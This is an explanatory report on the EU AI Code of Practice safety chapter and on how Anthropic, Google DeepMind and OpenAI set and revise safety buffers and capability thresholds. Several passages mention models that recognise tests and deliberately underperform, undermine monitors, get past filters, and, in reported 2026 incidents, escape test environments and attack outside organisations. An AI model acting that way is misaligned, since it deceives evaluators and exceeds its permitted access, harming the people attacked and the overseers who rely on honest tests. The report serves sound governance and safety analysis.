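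Most of the 21 companies that signed the whole Code will probably never need this chapter. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise it or to add criteria based on what a model can do.

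The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct a problem or withdraw a model, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (IDPC, 2025, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

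### From a scenario to a decision

Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. It must also look for others, for instance to public health or fundamental rights. Suppose a company is about to release a model that is very good at programming. For cyberattacks, the assessment might run like this, with invented details:

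| Measure in the Code | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Writes scenarios in which the risk becomes real | Criminals with little training use the model to break into a water company and stop its pumps |
| 3.4 | Estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be | "Unlikely" and "high impact" |
| 4.1 | Sets risk tiers and compares the model with them, including a safety margin | The next tier begins at 60 points on a test of hacking skill |
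| 4.2 | Decides whether to go ahead | The company releases the model, restricts it or holds it back |
| 7.2 | Explains the decision to the AI Office | The report states the margin and what would make the decision wrong |

The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. It then works out how the model could lead to the harm. The criminals would have to find a flaw in the water company's software, write a program to exploit it and stay hidden long enough to reach the pumps. Testers can concentrate on the steps where the criminals would need the model's help.

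The estimate can be rough. A company may give ranges for the probability and for the damage in euros, or it may write only "moderate" or "critical". Nobody could calculate a margin from such a word the way Dutch engineers calculate the height of a dike, so the company has to judge which level of ability would make the scenario plausible and set a tier at that level.

The Code requires tiers for the four named risks. These tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended something similar in 2024, and Anderljung was later one of the chapter's vice-chairs.

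A company may develop, use or sell a model only if it finds the risk acceptable with the margin included. If it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must also act, for example by limiting who can use the model or adding safeguards, and then assess the risk again. The Code does not define "soon".

The company explains all this in a Model Report, which resembles the safety case that UL 4600 requires for automated cars. The report gives details of the margin and lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the example, one condition might be that users can connect the model to a new kind of hacking tool. By listing that condition, the company tells the AI Office in advance that its justification would fail if this happened.

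The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model reaches the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send the part about the margin without delay. The company decides whether to release the model and doesn't need the Office to approve the report first, though the Office can challenge the decision afterwards. By contrast, the FDA must approve or clear many medical devices before they can be sold.

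### What the margin has to cover

Measure 4.1 requires the margin to account for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk and in the company's assessment and safeguards.

The main change in the sources of risk is that models can become more capable after an assessment. A released model can get better at hacking if its developer trains it further, or if users connect it to new tools or let it work longer on each problem. The water company may also become easier to attack, for example by putting more of its pumps online.

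An assessment can be wrong because the testers did not bring out the model's full ability, which the Code calls under-elicitation. For example, testers might give the model one attempt at each task when a criminal would give it a hundred. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce both problems, and put at least as much skill into drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in their scenario could. The safety margin covers the error that remains. It must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company whose earlier tests underestimated its models should allow for more error.

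Safeguards can also fail. Attackers may find wording that gets past a filter, someone may switch off a monitor, or the model itself may undermine the monitor. Under Appendix 3.3, the company has to consider how well its safeguards work now and how likely that is to change.

### The margin in numbers

The Code contains no formula for the margin, so the following calculation is an invented example of how a company might combine these uncertainties. The test of hacking skill has a scale from 0 to 100. The tier is at 60, and the model scores 45. The company adds 5 points because its testers may have missed some of the model's ability, and plans to recheck the model in six months. It can release the model if

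score + allowance for weak elicitation + monthly growth × months until the recheck < tier.

If the score grows by 1 point a month, the total is 45 + 5 + 6 = 56, and the model passes. At 3 points a month, the total is 45 + 5 + 18 = 68, and it fails. At that faster rate, the model's initial margin of 10 points lasts 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 months. The company could still release the model, but would have to repeat the test within that time. A Dutch dike also loses its spare height over time, but it takes decades.

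Now suppose the company scored the model with a filter that blocks requests for attack code, and the model scores 53 without the filter. The company might add 3 points to the total if attackers sometimes get past the filter, but it has to add all 8 if they can remove it.

| Allowance for the filter | Total after six months, at 1 point a month | Recheck needed within | Total after six months, at 3 points a month | Recheck needed within |
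|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 10 months | 68 | 3.3 months |
| 3 points | 59 | 7 months | 71 | 2.3 months |
| 8 points | 64 | 2 months | 76 | 3 weeks |

Doubt about the filter can therefore be enough to turn a pass into a fail, even with slow growth. The company could avoid having to judge the filter's reliability by testing the model without it from the start, which gives the same totals as the last row. But once the model reaches the tier, the company can justify selling it only by relying on stronger safeguards, and must then judge how reliable those are.

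Adding the allowances together assumes that all the errors reach their maximum at once. Independent errors rarely do, so if these are independent, the 5 and the 3 could be combined as the square root of 5² + 3², which is 5.8 instead of 8. The total at slow growth would then be 56.8 instead of 59. But a model that can recognise a test and hide its ability may also be good at evading a monitor. The errors would then be related, and simple addition would be the better choice.

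The calculation also assumes steady growth. If a new tool raises the score by 12 points in one day, the model passes the tier that day, and no recheck date would have helped. The company would need a rule to test the model before connecting it to the tool.

### How well people forecast AI progress

The monthly growth rate affects the result more than any other figure in the example, and it is a forecast. The Code relies on forecasts elsewhere too. One of its recitals tells companies to extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Under Measure 1.1, a company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 20% chance by March and 60% by September, and the company must explain its assumptions. Once a model is on the market,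 the company must also make its best efforts to collect information for these estimates.

Most such forecasts have recently been too low. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he still predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

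An error of that size would make the margin in the example too small. If the company forecast 1 point a month and the true figure was 3, the model would pass the tier after 3.3 months, 2.7 months before the planned recheck.

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies did better, and if anything expected slightly too much progress. This is encouraging, because companies make the forecasts under the Code, and an overestimate errs on the side of safety. But a company's forecast to the AI Office may well differ from its chief executive's public one. Predicting fast progress in public may attract investors, while the same prediction in a report to the AI Office could oblige the company to hold back a product. Companies may also base their estimates on surveys and aggregate forecasts, which are likely to come from the groups that Todd found too cautious.

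A company could adjust its forecast for past forecasting errors. If progress has been twice as fast as it forecast, it can double the assumed gain from 1 point a month to 2. The total after six months then becomes 62, so the company has to recheck within five months instead of six. The requirement to consider the accuracy of past assessments arguably already calls for something like this. The correction is uncertain because it rests on 18 months of unusually fast progress, which could slow just as companies raise their forecasts, and on forecasts of revenue and mathematics rather than hacking skill.

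### When a company has to look again

Because a forecast can fail, the Code also sets dates and events that oblige a company to repeat its work:

| What the company repeats | Latest date | What can bring it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Short tests, often automated | At points the company chooses, such as a date or an amount of training compute | Results from monitoring, or a serious incident |
| Model Report, with a full risk assessment | Every six months for its most capable models | New abilities, tools or uses; an incident; better test methods |
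| Review of its whole safety framework | Every 12 months | New ways of developing models; an incident; weaker safeguards |

In the yearly review under Measure 1.3, the company checks whether it has followed its own framework since the last review, and whether the framework will still suit the models it expects to develop and sell over the next 12 months. If the framework is adequate now but will not be for those models, the company must update it without undue delay and record what it changed and why.

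Under Measure 7.6, a company must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. If the company causes the change, for example by training the model further, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version. For changes outside its control, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". Suppose someone releases a free program that makes the model much better at hacking. Customers already have the model, and its developer might need weeks to test it with the new program.

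An incident at one company can oblige another to act, because the triggers include serious incidents and near misses involving similar models. Carmakers do not yet have such a rule for automated driving.

A company can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it as the company's top model within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already passed a full assessment. To use this last exception, the company must foresee no new kind of risk scenario, and the model's scores on short tests must be no higher than the older model's, apart from small differences that don't matter for the risk. The company must also allow a wide enough margin for error in that comparison. If the older model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another model for comparison or do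 the full assessment it skipped.

### Outside evaluators before and after release

Before release, both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model (Appendix 3.5). The outside evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and must not depend on the company for money, operations or management. The company has to give them enough access, information, computing power and time. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

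In the example, outsiders might get a score of 52 from the model that the company measured at 45. The company would then learn, before anyone could misuse the model, that its 5-point allowance was too small.

A company can go ahead without external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to an older one, or safer. It can also do so if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case it must account for the extra uncertainty, perhaps by raising the elicitation allowance from 5 points to 8, which would bring the total at slow growth to 59. The rule gives companies a modest incentive to find an evaluator, because a second measurement could justify a smaller allowance.

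Measure 3.5 requires a company that has released a model to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, including the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The company must also give them the version with the fewest safeguards, so that they can tell whether a low score reflects the model's limited ability or its safeguards. The company may not take legal action against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

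These measures are all evaluations, and the Code does not require an audit. Outsiders measure what the model can do, but the Code does not require anyone outside the company to check whether the tier is in the right place, whether the growth forecast is sensible or whether managers followed the framework. It mentions third-party auditors only as something a company may have, and it requires outside reviews of cybersecurity only when the company's own expertise is inadequate. The AI Office can examine the margin itself, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs had recommended 100 for the Office's AI safety unit.

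### What the public learns about margins

Signatories must report their safety margins to the AI Office but not to the public. Under Measure 10.2, they publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out commercial secrets and details that would help attackers. They must describe the results and safeguards in general terms in a published summary, but could state that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable without revealing whether the model was 1 point or 20 points below the tier.

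Some signatories have described their general approach to buffers in their own safety frameworks, which they began writing before the Code existed. But to judge the margin for a particular model, an outsider would need the model's measured score, the tier, each allowance and the date of the next test.

Secrecy is partly justified here because a list of the ways safeguards might fail would help attackers. But a company could publish the total margin and the recheck date without helping them much. Outside researchers could then compare the company's forecasts with what happened.

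### Should "appropriate" come with a number?

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the company uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer. This is stricter than it sounds, because the Code uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, beyond what most companies do. In the draft standard prEN 18228, the term means generally accepted good practice. A signatory to the Code could not easily defend a method of setting margins that researchers had shown to be unreliable.

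Still, the word sets no minimum. In the example, the company with growth of 3 points a month could lower its forecast to 1.5. The total after six months would then fall from 68 to 59, below the tier at 60, and the model would pass. The company could also raise the tier from 60 to 70, or choose an easier test. Each choice might look defensible, and the people making it know which answer would let the product go on sale. UN Regulation 157 prevents this for cut-ins by fixing the formula.

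A meaningful fixed number would be hard to set. Hacking and manipulation have no common scale. Even for a single risk, companies use different tests, and a 10-point gap may be large on one and small on another. Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. If the Code had set a margin in points on FrontierMath in July 2025, it would be of little use to a regulator today, because a model that scores 94% has almost no room left to show further progress. The Commission would also have to amend the Code each time researchers replaced a test, and companies would have a reason to train for the tests the Code named.

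The case for flexibility is stronger with a handful of companies than with thousands. The AI Office receives every signatory's Model Report, so it can compare their safety margins and question a company whose margin is much smaller than its competitors'. Over time, these comparisons could establish a practical minimum that isn't written into the Code. The Office would need enough skilled staff to make them, and they would not reveal a mistake that all the companies shared, such as forecasts that were too low.

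Measuring margins in time would partly solve this problem. The Code already sets exact numbers for deadlines, and margins in months can be compared across tests. If scores rise 3 points a month, for example, a 10-point margin lasts 3.3 months. The AI Office could require companies to report this figure under its existing power to demand information. It could then check the simplest condition, that the next test takes place before the margin runs out. The figure would still depend on each company's forecast of how fast scores will rise, but the Office could recalculate every margin with the same pessimistic forecast, much as the Fed tests banks against a single hypothetical recession.

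The chairs expected the chapter to need revision. They asked the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments. They also wanted a foresight unit because, in their experience, nobody at the Office was responsible for following frontier progress and working out what it meant for the Office's work. Such a unit could produce the common forecast. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought in 2025 that the chapter might influence what other countries expect of developers, which would make its gaps matter outside Europe too.

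### The first use of the new powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then, two incidents had raised the question of how well such developers control their models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google reported a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

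In October the Commission revealed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used (quoted from Euronews in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

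The Act may not apply to the incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

The dispute affects whether the Commission can enforce the margin during development. A company can wait until just before it puts a model on the market to carry out the full assessment, but these models caused damage earlier, in the company's own tests. Under the Code, signatories also promise to run short tests throughout development and to continue developing a model only while the risk is acceptable. If the Commission's powers begin only at release, it could not fine a company for breaking that promise before then, however small the margin was when the test began.

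## AI companies' safety frameworks and how their buffers were revised

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set itself a numerical safety buffer in September 2023, nearly two years before the EU Code of Practice asked its signatories for a margin. It dropped the number thirteen months later. Other AI companies have written similar frameworks, which state what they will do when their models reach dangerous levels of ability. Some American states now require large developers to publish such a framework, but each company writes its own and can change it.

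### The sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training such a model and its protections against misuse before releasing it.

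Anthropic measured the growth of its models in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and makes its training method twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the level of concern.

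The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 invented units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests give a warning from 100 units upwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99, sees no warning and continues training until the next test, at 4 × 99 = 396, which is still below 600.

| Buffer | Tests give a warning from | Last test without a warning | Next test | Outcome |
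|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 100 | 99 | 396 | The warning comes well before 600 |
| 4× | 150 | 149 | 596 | The warning comes with almost no room left |
| 3× | 200 | 199 | 796 | The model passes 600 before anyone tests it |

The latest possible warning comes when the model has reached two-thirds of the dangerous level (the interval, 4, divided by the buffer, 6). Anthropic wanted the remaining third so that training could continue while its staff ran the tests. If that third is about 200 units and training adds 50 units a week, they have about four weeks to finish.

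If the tests gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could resume once it had the safeguards, or had shown that the tests were too cautious and written new ones. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

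### Why Anthropic dropped the number

The buffer works only if testers know how a model's ability grows with effective compute. To set the warning at 100, they have to predict how a dangerous model at 600 would score on a test and how much lower a model with a sixth of its effective compute would score.

Anthropic could not do this reliably. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes its October 2024 review of the policy's first year. In one area of risk, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and instead relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic had also finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The company judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe.

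Version 2.0 (15 October 2024) kept the fourfold testing interval but extended the three-month interval to six months. It replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement that Anthropic argue that a model was far enough from the next threshold and informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect the model's scores. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic made these changes because the science of evaluation was too immature to specify the buffer's size precisely, and because the three-month schedule had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

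Both reasons are credible. But uncertainty about the right size of a buffer is usually a reason to make it larger, and Anthropic removed the only figure that let outsiders compare the buffer with the time between tests. Doubling that time also called for a larger buffer, because tools and fine-tuning could improve a model for twice as long before it was tested again.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the company's commitment not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

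### Version 3 and the conditional pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and withdrew that commitment. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as those able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

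Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic remains free to pause in that case, but it believes a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. In 2023 Anthropic took a stricter position, stating in its first policy that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

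When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it explained that it had rewritten the framework because the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

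Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly. A single company probably couldn't implement some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for higher levels. RAND, an American research institute, describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

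That openness counts in its favour, since if the company had quietly redefined level 4, it would have kept its promise in name only. The argument about competitors is harder to accept as a general rule, because every developer can make it, and if they all do, none has to stop.

### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and outside reviewers

Version 3 added two kinds of publication. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets itself goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and publicly grades its progress. It calls these goals ambitious but not hard commitments. Anthropic reported that by April 2026 it had met two of them, launching several experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both goals were modest, and the company replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

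Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already reported on. It describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

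The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report and decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must also approve it.

Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, requires an external review only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. In February the company said that none of its models required a review yet, though it was running pilots. Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review.

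The Trust approves the choice of reviewers, after Anthropic consults the board. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to publish their view of the report's reasoning and of what Anthropic left out. Their criticism can embarrass the company, but they have no power to stop it. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished earlier in future.

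About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, it does not examine whether the results were safe.

### Did Anthropic loosen its commitments as they began to bind?

When a company rewrites its framework without explaining why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or weakened a promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that this matters most close to important releases. Anthropic does explain its changes, but several came just as a commitment was about to cost it something:

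| Date | Change | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The testing interval for tools and fine-tuning rose from three months to six | Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each level before building models at the level below | It activated level 3 safeguards in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | It excluded more kinds of insiders from the attackers that level 3 security has to stop | It activated that security in the same month |
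| February 2026 | It dropped the unconditional promise to pause | Two weeks earlier, it had called it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research |

The timing of the revisions could be innocent. Companies discover what is wrong with a rule when they try to apply it, so revisions will cluster around the dates when rules begin to bind. Anthropic also activated its level 3 safeguards while still unsure whether its model needed them.

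But experience should sometimes lead to stricter rules. Anthropic added some, including a new threshold for state weapons programmes and the Trust's powers over external review. Most of these concern reporting and oversight, whereas the promises it removed could have required it to stop a training run.

The procedure for changing the policy offers limited protection because the company itself decides on the changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. By contrast, when the Federal Reserve revised its stress tests, the banks could comment but had no vote.

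### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) used a buffer but did not state its size. The company ran early warning tests with an alert threshold, set to flag when a model might reach a critical level of capability before the next round of tests. If faster progress made the buffer too small, the company could test more often or move the threshold. Anthropic's first buffer was based on the same reasoning, but Google DeepMind's framework did not give an interval and a ratio, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

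Stelling and colleagues compared the texts of Google DeepMind's framework and found that version 3.0, from September 2025, was less specific than the earlier one. The earlier threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new one mentions only substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company had said it would update its safety cases through further attack tests and revised threat models, but now says it may update them if monitoring makes this necessary. A new provision lets it consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose.

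Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. In hacking, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, while a Critical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The High level gives OpenAI some warning before a model reaches Critical, but the framework does not state how long a model should take to get from one to the other. OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical, but it describes the necessary security in detail only for High.

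OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which can also decide without the group. A board committee can reverse the decision. On paper, this is a stronger check than at Google DeepMind, which stopped naming its review bodies in version 3.0 of its framework.

The frameworks differ even in which dangers they include. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic postponed setting a threshold for hacking, and in version 3.0 it dropped the category, though it still tests for hacking (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The EU Code requires signatories to set a tier for cyberattacks, but Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal duties that go beyond its policy.

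### Grading twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues of the research organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, taken mainly from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

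| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | NVIDIA | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so immature science can't be the only reason scores are low. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt risk committees and internal audits from older industries but mostly have not.

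The scores measure written promises, so a company can do well while breaking its promises, and a careful company that publishes little will do badly. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, because version 3 appeared after the grading finished.

Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. Their results suggest that few companies could calculate such a margin. All twelve companies assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and eight scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds for their models' abilities. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of attacks that may get through.

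Companies did little better on the timing of tests, and seven scored 10% or less on how often they promised to test. Anterola and colleagues note that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had found requirements on test frequency in nine of twelve frameworks. Several companies therefore evidently mention test frequency without committing to a schedule. Anthropic earned full marks for combining a compute interval with a time limit. Naver, a South Korean company, came close by promising tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework sets deadlines for its reports instead of a compute interval.

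### One threshold for three companies

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders can check, with each company free to set stricter limits. They worry that companies with strict thresholds will face pressure to match competitors with vague ones. For AI that automates AI research, they propose that a model crosses the threshold if it makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

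These figures come from the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's refers to a doubled rate of progress over a year, and OpenAI's to a fivefold rate "for several months". Suppose AI normally improves by one point a month on some scale. At double speed, it gains 24 points in a year instead of 12. At five times the speed, it gains 15 points in three months instead of 3. Both gains are 12 points more than normal, so the two thresholds allow the same extra progress if "several months" means three. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to fit either.

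To apply the test, an auditor would take three steps:

1. Measure each model with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.
2. Calculate the normal rate of progress from a fixed past period. If the period moved forward with time, steady acceleration would raise the baseline and hide itself.
3. Compare the company's newest leading model with one released at least three months earlier.

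Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145. That is an increase of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the baseline rate of 16.4. Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

The equivalence holds only for those exact durations. A company that moved at four times the normal speed for a whole year would gain 36 extra points on the invented scale, three times as many as either threshold allows, without reaching the fivefold threshold. It would cross Anthropic's own threshold if AI had probably caused the acceleration.

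The test also gives no advance warning, because it can detect an acceleration only after it has lasted three months. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they want a minimum that every company could agree to. A company could also delay a release to stay below the threshold, so auditors might need to see internal models. The index cannot show whether progress sped up because AI did the research or because the company bought more computers.

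Shared thresholds have to be updated when companies keep changing their own. The proposal of 20 July quotes version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company had revised twelve days earlier. To cross the threshold in version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic saw over an extended period before AI contributed significantly. If human researchers alone would now make half their former progress, and AI tools restored the old pace, the tools would have doubled the rate but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic excludes this case because it sees no strong reason to expect further acceleration there.

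### From hacking skill to expected damage

Anterola and colleagues try to calculate how much harm a given cyberattack scenario would cause, a calculation that AI regulators lack. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success. For ransomware against large companies, one of their ten categories, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, with $4 million in damage per success, for a total of $100 billion. If a model like Mythos Preview were available to the public, it would add 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, or another $12 billion.

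The extra damage across all ten categories comes to $67.9 billion a year. If only vetted customers had access, it would fall to about $0.3 billion. Developers could use the same calculation to work out how effective their safeguards must be. To bring the damage below $1 billion, a figure taken from California's law on frontier AI, they would have to cut the public's effective access to about 1.5% of what it would otherwise be.

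These figures illustrate a method and are not reliable estimates. The 60% comes from a test in which the model completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied the chances of success at each stage of a similar attack, they got 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They do not resolve the difference between the two percentages. They also chose the figures for vetted access themselves rather than basing them on measurements. Their proposed minimum avoids most of these problems, because a model would cross it by completing the simulated attack even once.

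They could not set a minimum for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are too rare for success rates to be measured, and no available test is at once difficult enough, widely validated and broad enough to cover a whole attack.

### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic revised the definition of the higher threshold in May 2026.

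Earlier results show how hard it is to tell whether a model close to such a threshold has crossed it. In trials that measured how much Claude improved people's written laboratory plans, Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, according to Anterola and colleagues. Anthropic had chosen a factor of 2 in advance as the level of concern. Experts then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means little. A model that recognised the trial might also have deliberately given less help.

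Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In November 2026 it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

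His doubt concerns an assumption Anthropic made when it dropped the sixfold buffer. In its 2024 review, the company considered the missing buffer a minimal risk because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need numerical predictions later. If a new training method took the next model from well below the higher threshold to well above it, Anthropic would find out only by testing the finished model. Under version 3.4, it would then extend its level 3 protections to more uses but would not have to stop training or withdraw the model unless one of its two promises to delay applied.

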